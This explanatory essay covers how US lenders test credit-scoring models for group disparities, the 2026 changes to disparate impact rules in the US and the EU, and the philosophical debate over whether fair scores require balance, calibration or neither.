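For decades, US lenders have tested their models for differences between groups, but the usual tests cover all applicants without separating repayers from defaulters. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people about this work, including engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organizations. They had approached more than 100. The sample shows the range of lenders' practices but not how common each one is.

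Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair-lending team. These teams typically rate each model by risk and start by reviewing its inputs. Some lenders keep color-coded lists of variables. They ban "red" variables from models, analyze "yellow" ones further and accept "green" ones as clearly related to credit. Models that decide approvals or prices are then tested for differences in results.

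### Approval ratios and overall averages

The *adverse impact ratio* is one group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. In the main example, the lender approves 25% of group B and 75% of group A, so the ratio is 25/75 = 0.33. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Lenders also look at the difference between the two rates, which they call a *marginal effect*. Here it is 50 percentage points.

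The *standardized mean difference* compares average scores, so it doesn't need a cutoff. It divides the gap between the groups' averages by *σ*, the standard deviation of all applicants' scores:

SMD = (E[*S* | *G* = B] − E[*S* | *G* = A]) / *σ*.

The averages are 0.4 and 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the averages differ by one standard deviation. Like any comparison of overall averages, this doesn't test balance.

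One lawyer described a third approach, in which the lender checks whether the model's predictions would widen the gap between groups' past default rates. If they wouldn't, the lender considers the model low risk, because it believes the past rates justify the difference in results.

The table shows the results of these tests for groups A and B, whose scores are calibrated but unbalanced, and for groups E and F from the earlier example, whose scores are balanced but miscalibrated.

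| | A and B | E and F |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | 25/75 = 0.33 | 64/72 = 0.89 |
| Difference in approval rates | 50 points | 8 points |
| Standardized mean difference | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Gap in predicted default rates | 20 points | 4.8 points |
| Gap in actual default rates | 20 points | 20 points |
| Gap in average score, repayers | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Gap in average score, defaulters | 0.125 | 0 |

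Groups E and F have the same false rejection and false approval rates, but their adverse impact ratio is below 1. A group's approval rate is *μ* × FA + (1 − *μ*)(1 − FR), so it depends on the base rate *μ* as well as the two error rates. If group B had group A's error rates, the lender would approve 65.6% of group B and the ratio would be 0.875. The rest of the drop to 0.33 comes from the difference in error rates, but the ratio alone doesn't separate that effect from the effect of base rates.

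Both models would pass the comparison with past defaults, since neither predicts a wider gap than the real one. This comparison is closer to a test of calibration than of balance, but it is a weak test of calibration. If the lender gave a score of 0.5 to 250 people picked at random from group A and 0.1 to the other 750, the group's average score would still match its 20% default rate, even though the scores would not help predict which people default.

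Past default rates also come only from approved loans. In the main example, 10% of approved borrowers default in each group, so the lender's records show no gap between the groups. If the lender compared those records with its predictions for all applicants, the calibrated model would seem to create a 20-point gap. To avoid this, the lender would have to compare predictions and defaults for the same people, which in practice means approved borrowers.

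### Why lenders run these tests

Interviewees said regulators' examinations drove this work more than lawsuits did. US financial regulators can inspect a lender routinely, without waiting for a complaint. The lawyer whose employer uses past default rates said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

Regulators had not told lenders which measure to use or how large a gap was acceptable. An engineer told Black and colleagues that any reasonable test would do. Practice became more uniform where regulators signaled a preference. For instance, a CFPB paper on inferring race from surnames and addresses gave many lenders a way to test without asking customers their race. Another engineer said that they mostly test for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, though the law covers other characteristics too.

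Lenders therefore had little legal reason to test for balance. Testing for it is also harder than calculating an approval ratio, because it requires repayment records.

### Keeping race and sex out of the score

Two federal laws prohibit discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers housing, including mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all credit. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means basing a decision directly on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification.

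The ban on disparate treatment prevents lenders from correcting scores group by group. If people who score 0.2 default 15% of the time in one group and 25% in the other, calibrating within groups would change the scores of two people with identical applications to 0.15 and 0.25 because of their race or sex. US lenders therefore could not use the corrected model from Coots and colleagues' audit.

Methods for improving balance face the same obstacle. Pleiss and colleagues replace scores in only one group, and FAIM, which compromises between calibration and balance, uses a different conversion table for each group. A US lender can still add better data or remove an input for all applicants. These changes may narrow a gap, but they don't let the lender choose a group's average score.

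Some methods use group membership to train the model but not to score applicants. Their legal status is disputed, and the lenders in the interview study mostly avoid them. Many of these lenders don't let modelers see data on race. One engineer said modelers might learn that a model had to change without seeing the analysis that showed what was wrong. Another lender gives modelers an automatic bias check but limits how often they can run it, fearing that enough runs would indirectly reveal applicants' race.

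### The three steps of a disparate impact case

*Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) compares legal approaches to biased lending models and explains that a disparate impact case usually has three steps. First, the person suing must show that a practice produced worse results for a protected group. The lender can then defend the practice by showing a business justification. If the lender succeeds, the person suing must show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same business interest.

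In the main example, an adverse impact ratio of 0.33 would be strong evidence at the first step. The lender could reply that its scores predict default and are calibrated in both groups, and that everyone faces the same cutoff. The case would then depend on whether another model could predict about as well while refusing fewer people in group B.

None of the three steps requires equal average scores among repayers or among defaulters, but a gap in either could be useful evidence. A gap among repayers would show that the refusals fall partly on people in group B who would have repaid, and an alternative model that narrowed the gap might be easier to defend than one that only approved more people. However, a lender with a large gap could win if no suitable alternative existed, and a model that passed both balance tests could still face a claim because of its approval rates.

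### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders look for alternative models themselves when a model fails their tests. Most interviewees described *drop-one* analysis, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model, checks its accuracy and the gap between groups, and repeats this for the next input. A few lenders instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

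Suppose the original model has an AUC of 0.700 and an adverse impact ratio of 0.60, and dropping one input lowers the AUC to 0.692 and raises the ratio to 0.70. The AUC falls by about 1%, so a lender that accepts a drop of up to 2% could adopt the new model, while one that requires equal performance would reject it.

Many lenders are close to the second position. One vendor said modelers would argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. Another vendor pointed out that the same lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they would not accept a similar loss to reduce disparate impact. The fair-lending team only advises, so executives can keep the original model and accept the legal risk.

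A lender that compares candidate models only by their approval rates may choose one with worse balance. If two models are calibrated overall and the same people apply, Elzayn and Goldin's identity implies that the model with the larger mean squared error also has a larger net total of imbalance and miscalibration, even if its adverse impact ratio is better. A lender that cares about repayers would have to measure their scores separately for each candidate model.

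### Federal rules in late 2026

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, no longer recognizes disparate impact. Since 1977 it had included a statement that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, an analysis by the consumer advocacy group NCLC. The CFPB stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement before it changed the regulation, the law firm Venable reports in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

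The agency issued its final rule on April 22, 2026. The rule removed the effects test and states that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to the agency's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the effective date as July 21. In August the FTC also ended disparate-impact enforcement, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

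The CFPB changed the regulation, but only Congress can change ECOA. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the law as covering disparate impact, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. The Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims. Mortgage lenders therefore still face disparate impact claims, and the change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, according to LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

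The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued over the rule on October 29, 2026. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a statement from the NCLC, which helps represent the plaintiffs. The suit was the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

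The rule did not relax the ban on disparate treatment. It also stopped lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which serve disadvantaged groups. These programs had been one of the few ways lenders could offer easier terms to a particular group.

The effect on testing could be larger than the legal change suggests. In the interviews, which took place before the final rule, lenders said they tested mainly because examiners expected it. If federal examiners no longer ask about disparate impact, some lenders may stop looking for it, even though a borrower could still try to sue.

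### State rules

American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that still have strict rules against discrimination. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

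New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block it on September 3, 2026. Romero (2026) describes the complaint in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association alleges that the rule lets a challenger rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without having to show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. It also alleges that in home lending the rule makes the business prove that no less discriminatory option existed, which reverses the third step of the usual test.

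On that reading, a lender could face a challenge even over the model for groups E and F. The model's scores are balanced, but the lender approves 72% of one group and 64% of the other. The association argues that the surest way for lenders to avoid liability would be to consider race, which federal law forbids. This is the industry's account of the rule, and no judge had ruled on it when Romero wrote.

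States can also use their laws against unfair business practices. Gillis and colleagues explain that under the federal definition, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Charging reliable borrowers high interest rates might count as such an injury. But the definition doesn't require groups to have equal average scores, and seven states exempt most lenders from their unfair-practice laws.

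### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. Providers of such systems must manage risks, examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, keep technical documentation, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.

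These duties do not apply to credit scoring yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027. A table from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring among the systems covered by the delay, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same date for this category.

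The Act does not specify balance, calibration, an approval ratio or any other statistical test of fairness. Technical standards could specify one, and under the law a system that meets an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

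The Omnibus also extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. This could make it easier for a European lender to find out which group each applicant belongs to, but the lender would still not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### A legal case for compromise

Zehlike and colleagues argue that FAIM could help organizations comply with conflicting legal duties, including in credit scoring and under the AI Act. A lender must judge accurately whether people can repay, which favors calibration, but also avoid discrimination, which may favor balance. A score normally can't satisfy both fully, so a lender could choose weights for calibration and each kind of balance and record its reasons. A regulator could then see which errors the lender had tried hardest to reduce.

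One objection is that a lender can partly meet several statistical criteria without obeying the laws that apply to it. In a disparate impact case, a court asks whether the lender had a good reason for the practice and whether a better alternative existed. The court could not answer either question using the example weights that Zehlike and colleagues suggest for loans. No law specifies how much calibration a lender may give up for balance.

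FAIM's separate conversion tables are a more immediate problem because they could give different scores to a man and a woman with identical applications. In the US, that would be disparate treatment. EU law also restricts treating men and women differently when selling services, so a European lender would need a specific legal justification for such tables, whatever weights it chose.

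## Whether fairness requires balance, calibration or neither

The lending laws described above do not require equal average scores, but a lender can obey the law and still treat people unfairly. Philosophers disagree about whether a fair score has to be balanced, calibrated within groups, or neither. The impossibility theorem shows that a score usually cannot be both balanced and calibrated.

### The complaint of a reliable borrower

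Group B's 600 repayers would repay just as group A's 800 would, yet group B's repayers have an average score more than twice as high. This kind of complaint can arise even when a model is calibrated. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, points out that a model is calibrated if it gives everyone their group's base rate. Such a model would score everyone in group A at 0.2 and everyone in group B at 0.4. Under the pricing rule used earlier (5% interest plus 2 percentage points for every 0.1 of score), a reliable borrower would pay 9% in group A and 13% in group B, and only group membership would explain the difference.

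Supporters of balance think that a lender should score people alike if they behave alike, and should not penalize a reliable borrower for the defaults of others in the same group.

Among repayers, balance only requires equal average scores across groups, so it may do nothing for an individual in group A whom the lender wrongly refuses. In the main example, 125 repayers in group A score 0.5, and each is as badly off as any of the 375 repayers in group B with that score.

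To protect every repayer, a lender would need balance between all possible groups, not just races or sexes. Stewart proves that all repayers would then need the same score as each other, as would all defaulters. This is because each person counts as a group of one, whose average is that person's own score. A model can achieve such balance only by giving everybody the same score or by separating defaulters from repayers perfectly. A small tolerance barely helps, because if the averages of any two groups may differ by up to 0.05, no two repayers' scores may differ by more than 0.05.

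A supporter of balance therefore has to explain why it should hold between some groups and not others. History is a good reason to start with race and sex, but Stewart warns against fixing the list in advance, because new kinds of deprivation can make other groups matter.

### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a perfectly fair predictor can violate balance, so fairness cannot require it. In his example, each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to one of two rooms, here called Room 1 and Room 2. The coins differ in their chance of landing heads, and each has a label stating that chance. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads, which corresponds to default, if the score is above 0.5.

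| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Their average score | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| Tails people for whom the prediction was heads | 30% | 40% |
| Heads people for whom the prediction was tails | 10% | 40% |

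The base rate is 50% in both rooms and the scores are calibrated, but both balance conditions fail. Heads people have an average score of (9 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.125)/10 = 0.6875 in Room 1 and (6 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4)/10 = 0.52 in Room 2. The labels in Room 1 are more informative because they are further from 0.5, just as group J's scores were more informative than group H's.

Hedden applies eleven statistical tests of fairness to this setup, including equal error rates and equal approval rates. The predictor passes only calibration within groups. He concludes that fairness requires none of the other ten, and perhaps not calibration either.

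### How far the coin example reaches

It is hard to deny that the predictor is fair, because it ignores which room a person is in, it uses the one fact that matters, and no other method could predict better. Hedden suggests adding payoffs to the example to answer the objection that predictions can't be unfair when nothing depends on them. Suppose everyone paid interest according to their score, under the same pricing rule as before. Tails people would pay an average of 11.25% in Room 1 and 14.6% in Room 2. This resembles the gap between the repayers in groups A and B, but a person with a 0.6 coin would pay the same rate in either room.

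The argument is weaker when applied to lending instead of coins. One example is enough to refute the claim that every fair score is balanced, but a supporter of balance can still make a narrower claim, that fairness requires balance between social groups when a score predicts what people will do. Hedden accepts that race differs from the rooms in his coin example. Race has been the basis of oppression, and it influences both how people behave and the facts that a model uses.

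The argument also depends heavily on the random sorting. If the 40 people drew lots for their rooms, with 20 places in each, the chance of these particular 20 ending up in Room 1 would be about one in 138 billion. Smaller imbalances are more likely, but they would almost disappear in rooms of many thousands. So if repayers in two large social groups have clearly different average scores, something other than chance has linked the groups to the scores. The link may involve no unfairness, but it needs an explanation, which the lottery provides in the coin example.

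Hedden also gives a version without coins, in which the people scored by a calibrated model are sorted into two rooms at random. The model can be any that predicts something like default, even one whose inputs reflect past injustice. Balance between the rooms may fail, but the model treats nobody unfairly because of their room.

### People are not coins

*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò and two other colleagues. They accept his argument but deny that it applies to most machine learning. A coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. A lender can't test an applicant with repeated loans in the same way, so it has to predict from other people's records.

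This difference affects who has a complaint. The 750 people in group B who score 0.5 might consist of 375 with a real risk of 0.2 and 375 with a real risk of 0.8, whom the lender cannot tell apart. Those with a risk of 0.2 could object that their score overstates their risk, while the holder of an accurately labelled coin could make no such objection.

The reply leaves open whether balance is necessary for scores based on other people's records. It also works better against the coin version of Hedden's example than against the other version, which allows a model trained on many people. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) sympathize with the similar objection that real predictors never know anyone's objective chances, but do not defend it in detail.

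Another response is to revise equalized odds to compare people by their real risk at the time of the decision instead of by what happens later. Under this version, an applicant qualifies for a loan if their real risk is below the cutoff, even if they later default. The coin predictor then makes no errors in either room, because it correctly identifies every coin that is more likely to land heads.

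For groups A and B, the result depends on the real risks of the people who score 0.5. Suppose half of them have a real risk of 0.2 and half have a real risk of 0.8. Then 875 people in group A qualify and the lender refuses 125 of them (14%), while 625 people in group B qualify and the lender refuses 375 (60%). If everyone who scores 0.5 really has a risk of 0.5, the lender refuses nobody who qualifies. Half of the people with that score would default in either case, so an auditor with only scores and repayment records could not tell which was true. The revised condition matches the reliable borrower's complaint more closely, but it is much harder to test.

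### Unequal errors as a warning sign

Hedden's conclusion is compatible with treating imbalance as evidence that something may be wrong. He attributes such a view to the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who compares the ratio of false positive to false negative rates between groups. If the ratio differs, the decision-maker may be weighing the two errors differently depending on whom they affect. Hellman holds that calibration mainly concerns what to believe about a person, while error rates have more to do with how to treat them.

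In the main example, the lender applies the same cutoff of 0.3 to everyone, but the false rejection rate divided by the false approval rate is 15.6/37.5 = 0.42 for group A and 62.5/6.25 = 10 for group B. The ratios differ only because the scores are distributed differently in the two groups, which is another case of infra-marginality. They make the lender seem far more worried about bad loans in group B. An investigator who knew the cutoff could check directly for a double standard.

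A gap between groups in repayers' average scores is better evidence of a different problem, which is that the model may lack information about reliable people in one group. Short credit files could cause this. Hedden adds that the strength of this evidence depends on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains.

### Whether error rates matter in themselves

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher grading papers from two sections of a course, where every paper deserves either an A or a B.

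| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs that should have been As | 2 | 4 |
| Share of Bs that are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that being in Section 2 made this error four times as likely. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher grades both sections the same way. Long argues that if a higher error rate gives nobody a reason to prefer another group, nobody can complain that it is unfair.

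In Long's example, the teacher's Bs are equally reliable in both sections, but the As are not. In Section 1, 18 of the 20 As are deserved, compared with 6 of the 10 in Section 2. Long says that Filbert's risk of error was 20% in either section, but that is the chance that a student with a B deserved an A. Filbert is asking about the chance that a student who deserved an A would get a B. Long's answer works only if the teacher would have given Filbert's paper the same grade in Section 1.

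That assumption is hard to apply to lending. A repayer in group B who scores 0.5 would get the same score in group A with the same application. But if she had belonged to group A all her life, her application might have differed. In the US credit data described earlier, people who kept up with their debts had lower credit scores if their parents had been poor. Someone whose group membership has damaged her credit record does have a reason to prefer the other group.

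Long also rejects the idea that equal error rates provide equal opportunity. Suppose the lender knew which 1,400 people in groups A and B would repay but had money for only 700 loans. A fair lottery would give each of them a 50% chance, so false rejection rates would be about equal. A real lender doesn't know who will repay. To equalize the rates using calibrated scores, it has to apply different cutoffs to the two groups, which can mean refusing one person and approving another with the same risk.

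Equalizing error rates can work against a disadvantaged group. Long's example is a cash payment for defendants at high risk of rearrest. In lending, suppose everyone who scored above 0.3 got free debt advice. Among people who would repay anyway, 62.5% of group B and 15.6% of group A would receive it. Equalizing those rates would mean advising fewer people in group B or more in group A, even if group B needed the advice more.

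He does accept that error rates can matter indirectly. Each wrongful decision may do more damage in a community where such decisions are common, and that could justify a more lenient cutoff there.

### What a score means

Hedden and Long both defend calibration because they think a score should mean the same thing for every group. Suppose 20% of people who score 0.3 default in one group and 40% in another. A lender with a cutoff of 0.3 would in effect refuse people above a 20% risk in the first group and above a 40% risk in the second. Long argues that this is equivalent to openly setting different cutoffs, which would be unfair without a good reason. The objection applies even if the groups have the same base rate.

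Calibration within groups requires that the default rate at each score be the same in every group and match the score. Stewart suggests that fairness may require only that the rates be the same. If half of the people who score 0.8 default in each group, neither group is worse off than the other. But people with that score could still object that the lender overstates their risk, so accuracy may also be a matter of fairness.

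Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, a model gives the same score, meaning an 80% risk, to people in eight equal-sized groups formed by combining race, age and sex. One of these people is Emily, a 20-year-old white woman.

| Group | Members with Emily's score who have the predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
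| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, so calibration by race doesn't establish that 80% is the right figure for Emily. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. A person belongs to many classes with different rates, and it is unclear which rate applies to them. Calibration in every possible group would solve this problem, but only a perfect predictor can achieve that, because the people the model is wrong about also form a group. Hu adds that anyone who could find the right class for each person could look up the right probability directly and would not need calibration as a safeguard.

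The objection defeats the claim that calibration by race gives two individuals' scores the same meaning, but not the more modest claim that miscalibration can reveal a correctable error. In Hu's example, the score overstates women's risk and understates men's, and a lender would want to know that. Hu allows calibration to be used as a diagnostic in this way. The objection doesn't favor balance either, because an average over all the repayers in a group doesn't show how the model treats any one of them.

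### When miscalibration may be harmless

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on how people use the score. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which normally requires a practice that leaves members of a social group worse off.

In their first example, Ann and Bob use a website's scores to choose films. Watching a film is worth +1 if they like it and −1 if they don't, and skipping it is worth 0, so they should watch any film they have more than a 50% chance of liking. The scores are accurate for women but not for men, so Ann makes the best possible choices while Bob wastes time on films he is unlikely to enjoy. Equal error rates would not fix this, because mistakenly watching a film loses 0.2 on average if the true chance of liking it was 40%, but 0.8 if it was 10%.

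Their other example is a judge who labels defendants high or low risk. The judge uses different cutoffs for men and women, which equalizes error rates but leaves the labels uncalibrated. Loi and Heitz count only one harm, keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Among people who would not reoffend, this happens equally often to men and women, so Loi and Heitz conclude that the miscalibration discriminates against neither.

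That conclusion depends on whose harm is averaged. If a lender refused 20% of repayers in each group, it would wrongly refuse 160 of every 1,000 applicants in group A but 120 in group B. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that equal error rates need not mean equal harm when the average covers everyone in a group.

Lending has something in common with both cases. A lender that only approves or refuses loans is like the judge, while a borrower who uses her own score to decide whether she can manage a loan is more like Ann or Bob. If the lender uses the score to set the interest rate, miscalibration makes a group pay too much or too little for its risk, whatever the error rates are.

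Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, offers a hiring counterexample to the view that fairness requires calibration. Of 500 male and 500 female applicants, 180 men and 20 women are qualified, because past sexism kept women from gaining experience. For both sexes, the hiring committee correctly classifies 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones. It judges 194 men to be qualified, of whom 162 (84%) are, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27%) are. Its judgments have equal error rates but are far from calibrated. Calibrating them would mean making it easier for men to pass or harder for women, and few people would think that fairness to men requires this.

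He also applies Long's argument to calibration. An unqualified man has a 10% chance of passing, and he would have had the same chance as a woman, so miscalibration gives him no reason to prefer being a woman. If this reasoning shows that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, it shows the same for miscalibration that results from different base rates.

Unlike the committee, a lender eventually sees who repays, so it would find out if 73% of the women it approved defaulted, compared with 16% of the men. But it might have to treat sex as evidence of risk to correct its scores. Hedden describes a similar conflict with unlabeled coins. Every coin in one room has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in the other has a 30% chance, so scores can be calibrated only if they depend on the room. If fairness can't require both calibration and blindness to group membership, he would give up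 blindness. US lending law instead requires blindness to race and sex, even when that prevents calibration.

### Base rate tracking and Spanning

Some philosophers have looked for weaker conditions that keep part of what makes calibration attractive. Benjamin Eva proposed *base rate tracking*, which Hu and Nielsen and Stewart both discuss. It requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group:

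E[*S* | *G* = A] − *μ*(A) = E[*S* | *G* = B] − *μ*(B).

The condition requires average scores to differ between groups by exactly as much as default rates do. Groups A and B satisfy it because each group's average score equals its default rate. Groups E and F have balanced scores but do not satisfy it, because the average score minus the default rate is 0.248 − 0.2 = 0.048 for E and 0.296 − 0.4 = −0.104 for F.

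Base rate tracking, like calibration, conflicts with balance when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. In that case, if balance holds, the groups' average scores differ by less than their base rates do.

Eva's argument for preferring this condition to calibration uses a model that scores drivers by their credit. The four groups below are the same size.

| Drivers | Actual risk | Score |
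|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Young and old drivers have the same average risk, 3.75%, and the same average score, 7.5%. The scores are not calibrated by age, but Eva considers them fair because the errors cancel out, with old drivers doing worse than young ones at one score and better at the other. Hu is not persuaded. Credit has no connection with risk among young drivers, yet those with bad credit get twice the score of those with good credit. And an old driver with good credit gains nothing from the lenient scores given to old drivers with bad credit.

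Nielsen and Stewart propose a weaker condition, *Spanning*, which is compatible with equalized odds, by which they mean both balance conditions. Spanning requires each group's base rate to lie somewhere between the group's lowest and highest scores. If a quarter of a group defaults but everyone in it scores above 0.25, the model overstates the group's risk, and Spanning fails. They show that the conditions can hold together with an example of two groups of three people:

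| | Repayers' scores | Defaulters' scores | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Second group | 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3 | 2/3 |

In both groups, the average score is 1/3 for repayers and 2/3 for defaulters, so the score is balanced. Both base rates lie within the range of scores, so Spanning also holds. The score is not calibrated, because nobody who scores 1/3 defaults.

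The model in this example separates repayers from defaulters perfectly, which no lender can do, but groups E and F satisfy the same conditions without perfect separation. Their scores run from 0.1 to 0.6, a range that includes both base rates. They also show that Spanning allows people with the same score to have very different risks depending on their group. Of the people who score 0.6, 43% default in group E and 67% in group F, so a lender that priced loans by this score would charge them all the same rate.

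Nielsen and Stewart consider the worry that a company could satisfy Spanning with a trick, such as giving one person in each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1. They reply that the company could not also guarantee equalized odds without knowing who will default. In large groups, however, a lottery comes close to meeting both conditions. If the lender tossed a coin to give each applicant in groups A and B a score of 0.1 or 0.5, repayers and defaulters in both groups would average about 0.3, and both base rates would lie between the two scores. Nielsen and Stewart don't claim that these conditions are sufficient for fairness, and a lender would also need to meet some standard of accuracy.

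### Luck and past injustice

The case for balance assumes that people with the same outcome have behaved alike. In lending, the outcome also depends on luck. Suppose 1,000 equally careful borrowers each have a 10% chance of losing their job and defaulting. About 900 will repay, but they have done nothing to deserve a lower risk score than the other 100. If lenders should treat people who behave alike the same, all 1,000 should get a score of 0.1. A borrower who repays has a stronger complaint about a high score if she was already a safer borrower when she applied.

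Groups can differ in their exposure to bad luck. Suppose everyone in one group has a 10% chance of default, while equally careful people in another group each have a 20% chance because their jobs are less secure. If everyone's score matches their risk, the average scores of those who repay are 0.1 and 0.2, so balance fails even though the scores are accurate. The people in insecure jobs pay more to borrow because of their own circumstances, and the disagreement is about whether they, the lender or the public should bear that cost.

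Past injustice raises a further question about the evidence a lender uses. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares a predictive algorithm with one that processes camera footage. Both have unequal error rates across racial groups, and race influences the output of both, but they would still seem morally different if their false positive rates were made equal. The paper concludes that statistical tests miss something important. It also rejects Hellman's separate account of *compounding injustice*, the idea that acting on the effects of an earlier wrong can make that wrong worse. That account applies to both algorithms, so it can't explain the difference between them.

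Similarly, one lending model might rely on an applicant's own missed payments and another on the default rate in her neighborhood. The two could produce the same gaps in average scores, and past discrimination could have affected both kinds of data. But the neighborhood model counts other people's defaults against her, which is what the reliable borrower objected to. To tell the two models apart, an auditor has to look at their inputs as well as their average scores.

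### Fairness in the cutoff and in society

Long holds that the fairness of a decision depends largely on the cutoff, which should reflect how much harm each kind of error does. If only the lender's money counts, the cutoff in the main example is 30/(30 + 70) = 0.3. If a wrongful refusal also costs a reliable applicant 20 and a default also costs the borrower 30, the cutoff becomes 50/(50 + 100) = 0.33. If a wrongful refusal instead costs reliable people in group B 80, perhaps because the only other lenders nearby are very expensive, their cutoff becomes 110/(110 + 100) = 0.52, and the lender should approve the 750 people in group B who score 0.5.

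This reasoning does not depend on base rates. It would justify a more lenient cutoff for a group with few defaults if refusal hurt its members more, but not for a group with many defaults if the harms were the same. It also does not change the scores, so the gap between the two groups' repayers would still be 0.1875. Long makes the argument about detention, where he thinks the harms may well differ by race. In lending, US law would not allow a separate cutoff by race, and about half of the newly approved borrowers would default and be harmed by it.

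Hedden argues that the unfairness may lie in how a score is used, or in society, rather than in the score. He compares this to charging drivers to enter a city at busy times, which costs poorer commuters a larger share of their income. A government could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes. Likewise, the best response to unequal credit risk may be to keep an accurate score and change taxes, pay reparations or use different cutoffs.

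A lender has no power over taxes or reparations, and Hedden accepts that such remedies are often politically impossible. He writes that there can then be good reason to modify or stop using a fair algorithm because of the harm it does to a disadvantaged group, but he thinks it very unlikely that the right goal would be to satisfy a simple statistical condition. On his view, a lender might still have good reason to narrow the gap in average scores between the two groups' repayers, but the reason would be the harm from extra interest and refused loans, which the lender would have to weigh against any additional defaults.
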